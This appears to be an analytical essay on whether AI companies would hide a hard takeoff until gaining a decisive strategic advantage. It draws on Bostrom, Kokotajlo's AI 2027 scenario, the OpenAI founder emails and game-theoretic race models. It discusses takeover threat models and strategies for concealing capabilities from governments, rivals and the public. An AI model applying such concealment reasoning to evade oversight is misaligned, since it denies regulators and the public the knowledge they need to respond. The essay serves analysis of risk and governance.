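# Would AI developers hide a hard takeoff until they held a decisive advantage?

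## What would it mean to hide a hard takeoff?

An AI takeoff is the passage from AI that roughly matches people to AI that far surpasses them. In a hard takeoff, this takes days, weeks or a few months. Nobody has seen one, and researchers disagree about whether one will ever happen. If one began inside a company, its leaders would know about it before outsiders did. Some observers worry that they would deliberately hide it until their lead was too large for rivals or governments to do anything about.

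### Intelligence explosions and takeoffs

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the word "takeoff". The statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument leaves open how long each round of improvement would take.

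The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) gave an early explicit definition of "hard takeoff" in *Milestones for GISAI*, a post to a mailing list. The AI must improve itself without needing significant further help from people, and it must keep improving until it is well past human intelligence. He set no time limit, so an AI that took ten years would have qualified. Later writers made the term mostly about speed. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *AI takeoff* gives "minutes, days, or months". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), classified takeoffs by duration alone. According to the research group AI Impacts, his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

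The range of days to a few months spans Bostrom's fast and moderate categories, but it is the right range for a question about concealment because a company would have time to decide to hide the takeoff and some chance of succeeding. A takeoff that lasted minutes would be over before anyone could make that decision. If it lasted several years, the company would have to keep the secret through many rounds of hiring and fundraising while its rivals worked toward the same point.

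In his essay *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky used a bond to illustrate why a takeoff could be so fast. An investor who holds the bond and sets the interest aside accumulates returns in a straight line, y = mt, where y is the return so far, m the rate and t the time. If the investor uses the interest to buy more bonds, the returns obey dy/dt = my and grow exponentially. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking is like the investor who reinvests. Yudkowsky expected the real curve to be rougher. Either each improvement would yield too little to produce the next and progress would slow to a halt, or the process would run away, which he called going "FOOM". He thought a pace that people could comfortably follow was unlikely, because it would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

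One reader pointed out in the comments that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow. The quantity doubles about every ten years if m is 0.07 per year, and about every week if m is 0.7 per week. The speed of growth depends on the size of m and on whether m itself rises, and both have to be determined from evidence. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world, and he and Yudkowsky argued the point at length online in late 2008 without settling it.

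An intelligence explosion is therefore a possible cause of a hard takeoff, but either could happen without the other. AI systems might do most AI research and still need years to make large advances. Conversely, Yudkowsky suggested that computer hardware had advanced well beyond anyone's understanding of how to make it think, so a late insight by human researchers could produce a sudden jump in capability without AI systems doing any of the research.

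An intelligence explosion also has no obvious start. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mostly from its own work rather than other people's. In *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes on Bostrom's chapter, the researcher Katja Grace applied the idea to Google. If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its labour and its next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. This is feedback, but it is too weak to notice. A developer whose AI tools help to build the next AI tools could pass through many such stages before anyone inside was sure that something unusual was happening.

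In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for expecting a slow takeoff, the usual contrast to a hard one. He distinguished a breakthrough within a small group from a continuous and widely distributed acceleration. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is generally easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse versions of very powerful AI first, and those will already have transformed the world by the time very powerful AI arrives. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

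Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by current standards. World output now grows by roughly 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, and doubling it in four years would take growth of about 19 percent a year. How much a developer could hide depends on what outsiders had already seen. In Christiano's scenario, they have lived with very powerful AI for years before growth is fastest, and several developers probably have it. A company could hide its latest advance, but it could hardly hide that such advances were possible. In a hard takeoff, the public may have seen nothing more advanced than a fairly ordinary model beforehand.

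### Decisive strategic advantage

"Decisive strategic advantage", or "decisive advantage" for short, comes from chapter 5 of Bostrom's book. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarised it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this depends on the holder's situation, since technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The term therefore describes one party's lead over everyone else. As Grace pointed out, AI systems could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if different parties controlled different copies.

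Takeoff speed affects the size of the gap between the leading project and the next. In the historical cases Bostrom considered, that gap was a few months to a few years. If a takeoff takes less time than that, the leader may finish before the runner-up has begun. Even if the runner-up has begun, it may be too far behind to catch up when it matters, because the leader is improving faster.

In a dissent that Grace published with her summary, Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely. A reader objected that a team could dominate the world without outproducing it, and that overpowering the main armies might be enough. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.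 The required gain shrinks as budgets grow. By the same arithmetic, a developer that spends a hundred billion dollars needs a 100-fold gain. But Christiano's figure still shows that a "decisive" advantage is a far larger lead than being first to market with a better product.

Other readers of the same post argued over Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Was that a decisive advantage? Local allies joined them in large numbers, and European diseases did a good deal of the killing. One commenter thought this no objection at all, since an AI could also work through human factions. I think the example is most useful as a warning against counting only the leader's own resources. <br>

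*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise its opponents easily. Its supporters assume that the developer will stay in control of the AI. A second group expects the developer to lose control, so that nobody gets to use the advantage, and a third denies that AI will let one actor prevail over all others. The worry about a hidden takeoff arises mainly under the dominance doctrine. If either of the other views is right, a developer might still hide a takeoff, but it would be mistaken about what it could gain.

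### Degrees of secrecy

People use the word "secret" for four practices. A developer can withhold a model, admitting that it exists but declining to release it. It can keep its methods secret, so that outsiders know what the model does but not how to build one. It can hide that a capability exists. Or it can mislead others by saying or doing something meant to give them a false belief about what it has.

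To conceal a capability is to deliberately keep its existence or level from those who would respond to it, either by hiding it or by misleading them. A company that withholds a model or guards its methods is not concealing a capability in this sense, because rivals and governments still know there is something to respond to. Even strict secrecy about methods is therefore weak evidence that a company would conceal a takeoff.

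The borders are less tidy than the list. A company might truthfully announce a strong new model and leave out that the model now does most of the company's research. It has then admitted the model's existence and concealed its level. Another company might spend three weeks checking a startling result before telling anyone. For those three weeks it looks from outside exactly like a company that is hiding something, and only its intentions differ. (All of this concerns concealment by people and companies; whether an AI system might hide its own abilities from its developers is a different question.)

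Whom the secret is kept from also matters, because each audience can respond differently. The public can put pressure on politicians. Rival companies can spend more, copy what they can and hire people away. The developer's own government can inspect the project, restrict it or take it over, while foreign governments can spy on it or try to sabotage it. Bostrom expected large powers to want to monitor or control such work if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. In Grace's summary, he thought very large projects might be easy to watch, while small ones might be hard to trace if their founders planned for secrecy from the outset. He also acknowledged that the authorities might fail to notice.

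Hiding a hard takeoff could also mean hiding it from most of the developer's own staff, who could leak the news or refuse to continue if they knew. Bostrom distinguished the group that works on a project from the group that controls it, which can be much smaller. A handful of executives and researchers might therefore understand what was happening while most employees saw only their own part of the work.

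The table shows who would know that the capability exists in four invented cases.

| Degree of secrecy | Public | Rivals | Own government | Foreign governments | Most staff | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A company announces an AI that outperforms its own researchers and says it will not sell access. |
| Keeping methods secret | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A company sells access to the AI but tells only 40 employees how it trained it. |
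| Hiding the capability | No | No | Yes | No | No | A company briefs two senior officials and gives the project a dull internal name. |
| Misleading others | No | No | No | No | No | A company tells regulators that progress has stalled and presents an old model's test scores as its best. |

If a company tells only two government officials about its takeoff, it has hidden the takeoff from rivals and foreign governments, but not from its own government. That is closer to a military secret than a corporate one, and the officials might be the ones insisting on silence. The claim is most alarming if the company also hides the takeoff from its own government, because then no public authority could act.

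### The claim as a chain

Suppose that a hard takeoff does begin. For its developer to hide it all the way to a decisive advantage, five things have to happen:

1. The developer recognises the takeoff.
2. It wants to hide it.
3. It can hide it.
4. It keeps it hidden long enough.
5. It gains a decisive advantage by doing so.

"Long enough" may be shorter than the whole takeoff, because rivals and governments need time to respond. If the developer needs twelve weeks to reach a decisive advantage, and the others need five weeks to respond effectively after learning of the takeoff, the secret has to last only seven weeks. With a 5 percent chance of a serious leak each week, independent of the other weeks, the secret would have about a 70 percent chance of lasting that long (0.95⁷).

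The words "by doing so" also require that the developer gain its advantage through secrecy. A developer so far ahead that nobody could have stopped it, even with full knowledge, would have a decisive advantage but would not meet this condition.

If each of the five links in the chain has a 70 percent probability (an invented figure) and the links are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. A person who considered the links one at a time might still think the whole story likely, because each link is more likely than not.

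That calculation holds only if the links are independent, and there is little reason to think they are. Suppose takeoffs come in two equally likely kinds. In one, a small team directs many AI workers, everything moves quickly, and each link holds with probability 95 percent. In the other, thousands of people are involved and each link holds with probability 45 percent. Each link still has an average probability of 70 percent, but the whole chain of five now holds about 77 percent of the time in the first kind and 2 percent in the second. The average is about 40 percent, more than double the earlier answer.

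Dependence between the links can also lower the probability that all of them hold. A more dramatic takeoff might make the developer more eager to hide it but less able to, because more people would notice. Five links that each hold 70 percent of the time might never all hold at once, or they might always hold or fail together, so the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from zero to 70 percent.

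Multiplying the estimates works if each one is conditional on the earlier links holding. For example, the third estimate should be the chance that a developer can hide a takeoff given that it has recognised one and wants to hide it. That may differ a good deal from the chance for a random developer, since a company that wanted secrecy might have spent years arranging its offices, contracts and computer systems to allow it.

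## Why might a leading developer want to hide one?

Within weeks of launching OpenAI in December 2015, its founders were discussing whether to become more secretive. Someone had written to Elon Musk, one of the founders, to warn that the company's approach could make AI more dangerous, and had linked to a blog post called "Should AI Be Open?". Ilya Sutskever, another founder, discussed the argument in an email to Musk and two colleagues on 2 January 2016.

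Sutskever argued that if a hard takeoff occurs, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then a company that publishes everything makes it easy for "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware to build unsafe AI (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2024). He concluded that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. In his view, everyone would benefit from the AI once it was built, but the company need not share the science. Musk replied "Yup".

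OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued it. His side complained that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). OpenAI wanted to show that he had accepted secrecy years earlier. The email is good evidence that the founders expected OpenAI to become less open as AI advanced, but it does little to show that they planned to hide a takeoff, because Sutskever proposed keeping only methods secret.

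### From Bostrom to *AI 2027*

Bostrom reached a similar view of published science in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), where he asked what would be good for the world rather than what would be profitable for an individual company. His main worry was that if everyone has the same algorithms, the front-runner has almost no lead and can't pause without being overtaken. For example, it might need six months to build and test controls after the rest of the AI works. It could finish that work and still be ahead if its nearest rival were nine months behind, but if the rival were two months behind, it would have to skip the work or lose its place. A careful developer could therefore have an unselfish reason for secrecy.

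Bostrom also considered a project that starts open and closes at the right moment, which is roughly what Sutskever had proposed. He objected that people favour openness partly because they hope it will stop a small group from monopolising AI, and a company that can withdraw its openness whenever it likes gives them no assurance of that.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted how open developers will be, rather than discussing how open they should be as Sutskever and Bostrom did. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), he used "AGI" for a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after developing it. He expected them to wait longer to announce AGI, while using it to automate their own research. During that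 time, he thought, only the leadership, the security staff and a few teams would know what the latest systems could do.

Kokotajlo thinks secrecy would be a disaster, because a few dozen people would have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy, with hardly anyone to check their work. He used to think secrecy was safer but has changed his mind. He bases his forecast on his reading of the leaders' motives and on a comparison with the Manhattan Project. He acknowledges that the forecast could be wrong if, for example, training AGI requires millions of interactions with customers.

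The same month, he and four co-authors published a detailed story of how this might go, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). In January 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has a model called Agent-2 that can triple the pace of its research on algorithms. OpenBrain decides not to release the model, officially because of the dangers, but its executives also want to concentrate on internal research. Only 200 employees, about 50 American officials and a number of Chinese spies know Agent-2's full abilities. Ten of those employees work on alignment (making the AI pursue the goals its developers intend). The British government has an agreement to see new models before deployment, but OpenBrain has defined "deployment" as release to outsiders, so the government does not learn about Agent-2.

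In the scenario *AI 2027*, China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February. In July, other American companies release models that approach the level OpenBrain had reached in January, and OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and selling a smaller version of its newer model, Agent-3. It keeps the next model, Agent-4, to itself until October, when a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo about it. In the version where the race continues, superintelligence arrives in December, about two months after the secret gets out.

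AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but a scenario can only show that a chain of events is internally consistent. This one is interesting mainly because OpenBrain's secrecy is so incomplete. The company hides a great deal from the public, but its most dangerous foreign rival knows about Agent-2 almost from the start.

### Six reasons for secrecy

A developer might hide a takeoff for any of six reasons, and they differ in whom it has to deceive and for how long.

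| Reason for secrecy | Whom the developer keeps in the dark | When the reason runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Not spurring rivals | Other companies and foreign projects | When they can no longer catch up, or have found out anyway |
| Avoiding theft | Foreign spies, criminals and rivals | When the model and methods are secure |
| Avoiding sabotage | Hostile governments | When the project could survive an attack |
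| Avoiding shutdown or nationalisation | Its own government, or the parts likely to object | When the government consents, or can no longer stop it |
| Avoiding public alarm | The public, the press and most staff | When the company can make a convincing case for its AI |
| Wanting power | Everyone who could resist | When it has a decisive advantage |

**Rivals.** A developer that announces a breakthrough shows its rivals that it is possible and may help them raise money to copy it. This gives the developer a reason to keep quiet while rivals could still catch up, which may well mean until it has a decisive advantage. The careful developer in Bostrom's example is an exception, because it needs its lead only for the six months its safety work takes and could then tell everyone.

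The reason also depends on rivals being able to race harder than they already are. Kokotajlo used to think announcements would make them do so, but now thinks they will be "racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He may be right, but a chief executive who disagreed would still say nothing.

A company can sometimes hold rivals back by releasing a model. In October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, emailed his board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (email disclosed in Musk's lawsuit, quoted in Willison 2026). GPT-3 was more than two years old by then, and a company could release a model with such dated capabilities while hiding its best one.

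**Theft.** A developer that fears theft has some reason to hide what its AI can do, since thieves go after what they know to be valuable. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders order the theft of Agent-2 when they recognise how important it is. But fear of theft is mainly a reason to secure the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run it). Methods are harder to protect than weights because an employee can pass on a good idea in conversation. Even so, the company could reveal what its AI can do as soon as it trusted its security, which might be long before it had a decisive advantage.

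A developer might hide a hard takeoff to avoid sabotage, since a foreign government that expected to lose might attack the project. In *AI 2027*, the American president responds to China's theft of an American AI model with cyberattacks on China's leading developer, and the White House later asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres. The cyberattacks do little damage because China has concentrated 40 percent of its AI computing power at a site cut off from outside networks. A developer with that kind of protection could safely reveal its progress. One that could never protect itself would want to stay hidden until nobody dared or was able to attack. The secrecy could therefore be short or very long, depending on how well the developer could protect itself.

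**Shutdown or nationalisation.** Bostrom thought that openness about capabilities would make nationalisation more likely, because a government could see when and where to step in. He thought openness about science and code might make it less likely, because a government gains much less from taking over one company once many groups have the methods. A company that cared only about staying out of government hands would therefore publish its methods and hide its results, which is nearly the opposite of what Sutskever recommended. It would have to keep hiding them until the government agreed to leave it alone or was too late to intervene.

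A leading developer might hide a takeoff to avoid alarming the public, which executives have some reason to fear. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by late April 2026 prosecutors had charged a 20-year-old man with firebombing Sam Altman's house, and that somebody drove past and shot at it two days after that attack. People already knew that OpenAI was trying to build very powerful AI, so hiding one more advance might not have prevented the attacks.

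A company that expected an outcry might wait until it had good safety test results and some popular uses to announce along with the AI. That could take weeks or years. If the news leaked first, the outcry would probably be worse. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a leaked memo causes a "massive backlash", and Congress subpoenas the company's executives.

**Power.** Someone who wants to dominate others has to hide the takeoff from everyone who could resist until it is too late for them to do so. This is the only one of the six reasons for which a decisive advantage is the goal, since for the others it is at most the point at which secrecy stops being useful.

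OpenAI's founders took seriously the possibility that someone would use AGI to become a dictator. In the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman)*, Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman told Musk that the company existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so they objected to a structure that would let him become a dictator if he chose. Musk had the same fear about Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival company DeepMind. The emails show that leading people in the industry distrusted one another's ambitions, but they don't establish whether any of them had such ambitions.

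Kokotajlo worries less about people who set out to seize power than about decent people who end up with it. Leaders who had made reckless decisions in secret might fear a trial if they gave up control, and might ask their AI how to avoid one. They could therefore keep a secret after its original purpose had passed. Suppose a company says nothing for a month while it improves its security. It then has to explain that silence, which gets harder with each month that follows. The table's last column therefore shows when the company *could* stop hiding the takeoff without defeating its original purpose, though it might not stop then.

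### A secret shared with the White House

Kokotajlo expects a developer's leaders to keep the president informed, even if they fear the government and care only about their own power. If the president knows nothing and an employee blows the whistle, the White House may panic and shut the project down. If company leaders have already told him that the technology is dangerous and that they need his help to keep it from China, he will see the whistleblower as a traitor.

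The president is also a useful ally who can help the company improve its security and discredit leaks. Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could shut the project down without the president's approval. The president would probably lack the expertise to judge whether the AI was safe, and he would be reluctant to ask many outside experts because each of them might talk. *AI 2027* argues in its notes that Congress and the courts would be too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed to intervene. It adds that the White House could cut red tape, override state laws and perhaps even slow down the company's competitors.

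This argument is stronger the longer the takeoff lasts, because a leak becomes more likely. At the previous section's invented rate of a 5 percent chance of a serious leak each week, the chance of a leak is about 71 percent over 24 weeks and about 19 percent over four. If a White House caught by surprise would shut the project down half the time, silence carries a 35 percent risk of a shutdown over 24 weeks and a 9 percent risk over four. If telling the president carries a 15 percent risk that he stops the project or takes it over, the company runs less risk by telling him about the six-month takeoff and keeping quiet about the four-week one. Kokotajlo is describing a secret that lasts for months. His reasoning is weaker for the fastest takeoffs, where the company might hope to finish before anybody talked.

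The president might also be a less comfortable ally than the argument assumes. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain tells the president early and still loses some of its independence. A cabinet member raises nationalisation the same month OpenBrain presents Agent-2, but advisers talk the president out of it. After the October leak, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, then makes the company share control with a committee that includes government officials.

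If Kokotajlo is right, the people left in the dark would be the public, Congress, America's allies and most scientists. He expects the Chinese government to find out whatever the company does, and points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. A secret of that sort would let a few executives and officials escape scrutiny. It would be much less use for surprising the foreign rival best able to respond, so his forecast, alarming as it is, falls some way short of a takeoff that stays hidden from everyone who could stop it. (He wants governments to require public reporting that would make even the more limited secret impossible.)

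### Reasons to tell people

Secrecy has disadvantages too, or AI companies would never have released their models. Selling access to a model brings in revenue, and a popular product helps to persuade investors. When OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, it already had one of the most widely used apps in the world. A company would probably struggle to raise that much for a product it refused to describe.

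Openness also helps a company hire. Bostrom observed that researchers like to work where they can publish, because publications build their reputations, and he suspected that this mattered especially to the most talented young researchers. Even Sutskever, in the email that recommended becoming less open later, called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" for recruitment in the short term. Bostrom also mentioned the smaller benefits of letting managers compare their research with outside work and show it off.

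A developer that wants prestige could take credit for its AI's discoveries and still hide how capable the AI is. If the AI found a cure for a disease, the company would want people to know, but it could announce the cure and say little about how much of the work the AI had done.

Some founders like releasing things, but that preference may not last long in a takeoff. In a 2023 essay, Altman warned that the harms of releasing OpenAI's models might come to outweigh the benefits, in which case "we would significantly change our plans". *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* highlights this passage. One of the harms he listed was "accelerating an unsafe race", so he had already said publicly that he might stop releasing models for much the same reason that might lead him to hide a takeoff.

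A developer might also want to persuade governments to act. If its results frightened its leaders, they might want rules that bound competitors too, and they would have to show officials why. They could do this in private, in which case the public would know no more than before. Competitors that are falling behind have a stronger reason to speak out publicly. In *AI 2027*, the trailing American companies demand immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but by then the president is on OpenBrain's side.

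Most of these reasons weaken once AI does the research. A company that can run thousands of AI researchers has less need to attract human ones. Selling access to its models also takes up chips that could be running experiments. The company could go on selling an older model for revenue and show the new one to a few large investors under strict confidentiality. Private investors have paid for projects costing tens of billions of dollars before, such as the Channel Tunnel and large gas developments, without waiting for millions of users. But those investors could discuss openly what they were buying. Investors in a secret takeoff would have to be told enough to persuade them to pay, and each of them would be another person who could leak the secret.

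Sceptics who debated the point online in 2025 thought that the market would still push companies to release their best models. Several developers are likely to be close in capability, so a company that withholds its best model gives competitors a chance to win its customers. An AI powerful enough to cause an intelligence explosion would also be worth a great deal of money, which the company would forgo by not selling it. OpenBrain's announcement in July 2027 is consistent with this argument, since it comes only when rivals have something comparable to sell.

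The same sceptics argued that cheap models already do much of the work that expensive ones can do, so competition reduces the value of each further gain in intelligence. This is in tension with the claim that the best model would be too valuable to hide. If customers are happy with a cheaper model, the company loses little by keeping the better one to itself. But it may also gain less from having the better model, which would give it less reason to hide it.

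A hard takeoff is short, so hiding one would lose a developer much less revenue than hiding a model for years. If the hidden model would have earned an extra $2 billion a month, keeping it back for two years would cost $48 billion, which few companies could bear, but keeping it back for one month would cost only $2 billion. Secrecy would also take months to hurt hiring and fundraising. Commercial pressure to release is therefore strong evidence against a long secret but rather weak evidence against one that lasts a few weeks.

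A developer may not even have to decide to hide a short takeoff. *AI 2027* notes that a few months often pass between a company's internal results and a release, partly because the company tests the model for dangerous behaviour. A takeoff lasting eight weeks could begin and end within that delay. The company's leaders would only have to follow their usual schedule and not mention that anything unusual had happened.

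## When do models of races predict that the leader hides a breakthrough?

Researchers have studied choices like this with mathematical models of races, in which companies or states compete for a prize and may not know how far their rivals have got. Some models show whether the leader gains by hiding a breakthrough, and others show whether secrecy makes a disaster more likely. The leader's best choice may not be the safest one, since a company might profit from a secret that endangers everyone else, or might publicise a lead when secrecy would be safer.

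### A race with a shortcut

In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) model two firms racing to develop the same product. The first to finish wins the whole prize, and both pay running costs until then. Each firm can develop the product with an old technology or first look for a new one that would make development much faster. One of their examples is the race for a COVID-19 vaccine. AstraZeneca and Janssen used viral vectors, an established method, while Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used messenger RNA, which nobody had yet put to practical use. In an AI race, the old technology could be research by people, the new one an AI that does the research itself, and the product whatever gives its owner a decisive advantage.

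Each step succeeds at a random time, but has an average rate of success. The values in this table are invented for an example below.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| λL | Rate of finishing with the old technology | 1 per year |
| λH | Rate of finishing with the new technology | 4 per year |
| μ | Rate at which research finds the new technology | 2 per year |
| Π | Prize for finishing first | Varies |
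| c | Each firm's running cost | 1 per year |
| β | Chance that a firm which kept its discovery secret may go on using it after a rival patents it | 0 or 1 |

A firm using the old technology takes a year on average to finish. Finding the new technology takes six months on average and finishing with it takes another three, so searching for it is worthwhile for a firm that is level with its rival.

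Now suppose one firm makes the breakthrough and its rival hears about it. If the rival keeps researching, it has a one in three chance of finding the new technology before the leader finishes, because its research succeeds at rate 2 and the leader's development at rate 4. It would then be level with the leader and win half the time, so its overall chance of winning is one in six. If it drops the research and tries to finish first with the old technology, its chance is one in five. The rival therefore does better to use the old technology, which Kim and Poggi call a fall-back strategy.

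In this model, the leader hides its breakthrough so that the rival, unaware of it, keeps looking for one too instead of falling back. This raises the leader's chance of winning from four in five to five in six.

If the rival would do the same thing whether or not it knew about a breakthrough, the leader gains nothing by hiding it. Suppose research succeeded at rate 3 instead of 2. An informed rival would then win about 21 percent of the time by researching and 20 percent by sprinting, so it would keep researching. Kim and Poggi find that firms in this position patent their discovery and sell a licence. If Kokotajlo is right that AI companies are already racing about as hard as they can, that would remove much of this reason for secrecy too.

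The uninformed rival can still infer that the longer the research goes on, the more likely it is that somebody has made the breakthrough. But a firm with the new technology usually finishes soon afterwards, so each month without a winner is also evidence that nobody has it yet. With the values in the table, the rival never puts the chance that the leader has the breakthrough above 50 percent. If finishing with the new technology took one month on average instead of three, that maximum would be about 17 percent. A rival that reasons this way would therefore suspect the leader less if takeoff were very fast than if it were slower.

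Patents complicate the choice of whether to hide a breakthrough. A firm that patents it can offer its rival a licence at a take-it-or-leave-it price. Both firms then use the faster method, so the race ends sooner and they save running costs, most of which the patent holder can collect through the fee. But the rival also learns from the patent that the breakthrough has happened, which improves its alternative to buying a licence and so limits the fee. If the discoverer stays silent, its rival may patent first. The discoverer could then keep using its discovery at β = 1, but would have to buy a licence for it at β = 0.

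Kim and Poggi prove that both firms hide their discoveries when β and the stakes are high enough. They measure the stakes by λLΠ/c, the prize relative to what it would cost to win it with the old technology. When β is low or the stakes are only moderate, firms disclose and license. In between, there is a range where neither pattern is stable, and Kim and Poggi expect firms to patent some of the time. If firms could see each other's research progress, the discoverer would always patent, because its rival would already know about the discovery.

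### A worked example

My own calculation of how large the stakes have to be uses the payoffs in Kim and Poggi's paper and the values in the table, with β = 1.

If both firms have the new technology, each wins half the time and the race lasts an eighth of a year on average, so each firm's position is worth 0.5Π − 0.125. If the rival refuses a licence and sprints with the old technology, its position is worth 0.2Π − 0.2, so it will pay at most the difference, 0.3Π + 0.075, for a licence. A discoverer that patents and licenses at that price therefore gets a total of 0.8Π − 0.05.

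If the discoverer hides the breakthrough and the rival keeps researching, the discoverer wins five times in six. The race lasts about 0.21 years on average, and the secret is worth (5Π − 1.25)/6. Compared with licensing, hiding gains the discoverer a thirtieth of the prize and loses it about 0.16 in costs and fees, however large the prize is. A small prize therefore favours licensing and a large one favours hiding. The two are equal at Π = 4.75, which agrees with the thresholds in the paper. (The values lie on the edge of the range for which Kim and Poggi prove that firms hide, but an uninformed rival still cannot do better than to keep researching.)

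Suppose the prize is 10, equal to ten years' running costs. The table adds two cases without patents, in which the developer either publishes its method for anyone to copy or announces the breakthrough but keeps the method to itself.

| What the discoverer does | Value to the discoverer when Π = 10 |
|---|---|
| Publishes the method, which the rival copies for nothing | 4.875 |
| Hides the breakthrough, with β = 0 | 7.1 |
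| Announces the breakthrough but keeps the method secret | 7.8 |
| Patents the method and licenses it | 7.95 |
| Hides the breakthrough, with β = 1 | 8.125 |

Hiding beats licensing at this prize only if β is above about 0.83. Even at β = 1, the discoverer gains little by hiding the breakthrough's existence. Keeping the method secret, the kind of secrecy Sutskever recommended in his email, raises the discoverer's value from 4.875 to 7.8, which is about nine-tenths of the total gain from secrecy. Hiding the breakthrough as well adds only another 0.325.

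A faster takeoff makes hiding less attractive in this model. If the new technology let its owner finish in one month on average, the prize would have to exceed about 12.9, up from 4.75, for hiding to beat licensing. At that speed, the rival's knowledge would barely matter, because the leader would win 92 percent of the time against an informed rival and 93 percent against an uninformed one.

These gains are small because the rival's best response in the model is to sprint with an inferior technology. Executives who fear disclosure worry about stronger responses, such as theft, a flood of new money for competitors, or a government takeover. If announcing the breakthrough created even a 10 percent chance that a government would shut the project down, the value of announcing it in the three-month example would fall from 7.8 to about 7.0, while the value of hiding it successfully would remain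 8.125. The shutdown risk would then be a much larger reason to hide than anything in the original model.

Patents and licences also suit AI poorly. A rival can use a patented training method inside its own data centres, where the patent holder would have great trouble detecting it. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) explains that patents and confidentiality agreements often fail to protect a disclosed idea because the owner has to discover the misuse, gather evidence and go to court, and in principle would have to watch every possible use. An AI developer that disclosed its method might therefore end up closer to the first row of the table than to the fourth.

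In Kim and Poggi's model, a developer whose rivals can't stop it from using its own methods is much like a firm with β = 1. Without workable patents, the threshold of 4.75 also disappears. The discoverer can either hide the breakthrough or announce it and get nothing in return, and hiding is slightly better for any prize worth racing for. Kim and Poggi also cite a 2023 model by Chatterjee and colleagues in which rivals can copy whatever a firm discloses. In that model, high rewards for the final discovery also lead firms to withhold intermediate ones, so the prediction that high stakes favour secrecy doesn't depend on the details of patent law.

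### Knowing too much about rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) addresses a separate question, whether secrecy makes a race more dangerous. It concludes that teams can become more reckless when they know more about one another.

In their model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so at an enmity of 1 it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

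If two teams had an enmity of 0.9 and a known capability gap of 0.45, and the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the laggard could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.35. Winning would then be worth almost 0.35 to the laggard and losing only 0.08, so it would cut. The leader foresees this and lowers its own safety to 0.5 first. The laggard would now have to cut to 0.05 to win, which would gain it nothing because losing is also worth 0.05. The leader wins, with a 50 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so races are most dangerous when the teams know they are nearly level.

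When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to win and can be careful, while a weak team takes risks. But a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which seldom happens when capabilities vary widely. Making everyone's capability public usually raises the risk, because teams that know they are nearly tied also take risks, and near-ties are more common than races in which every team is weak.

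Armstrong and colleagues give general formulas for the risk. These figures come from applying those formulas to two teams, each equally likely to have any capability from zero to a maximum.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1.44 | 0.9 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
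| 3 | 0.9 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

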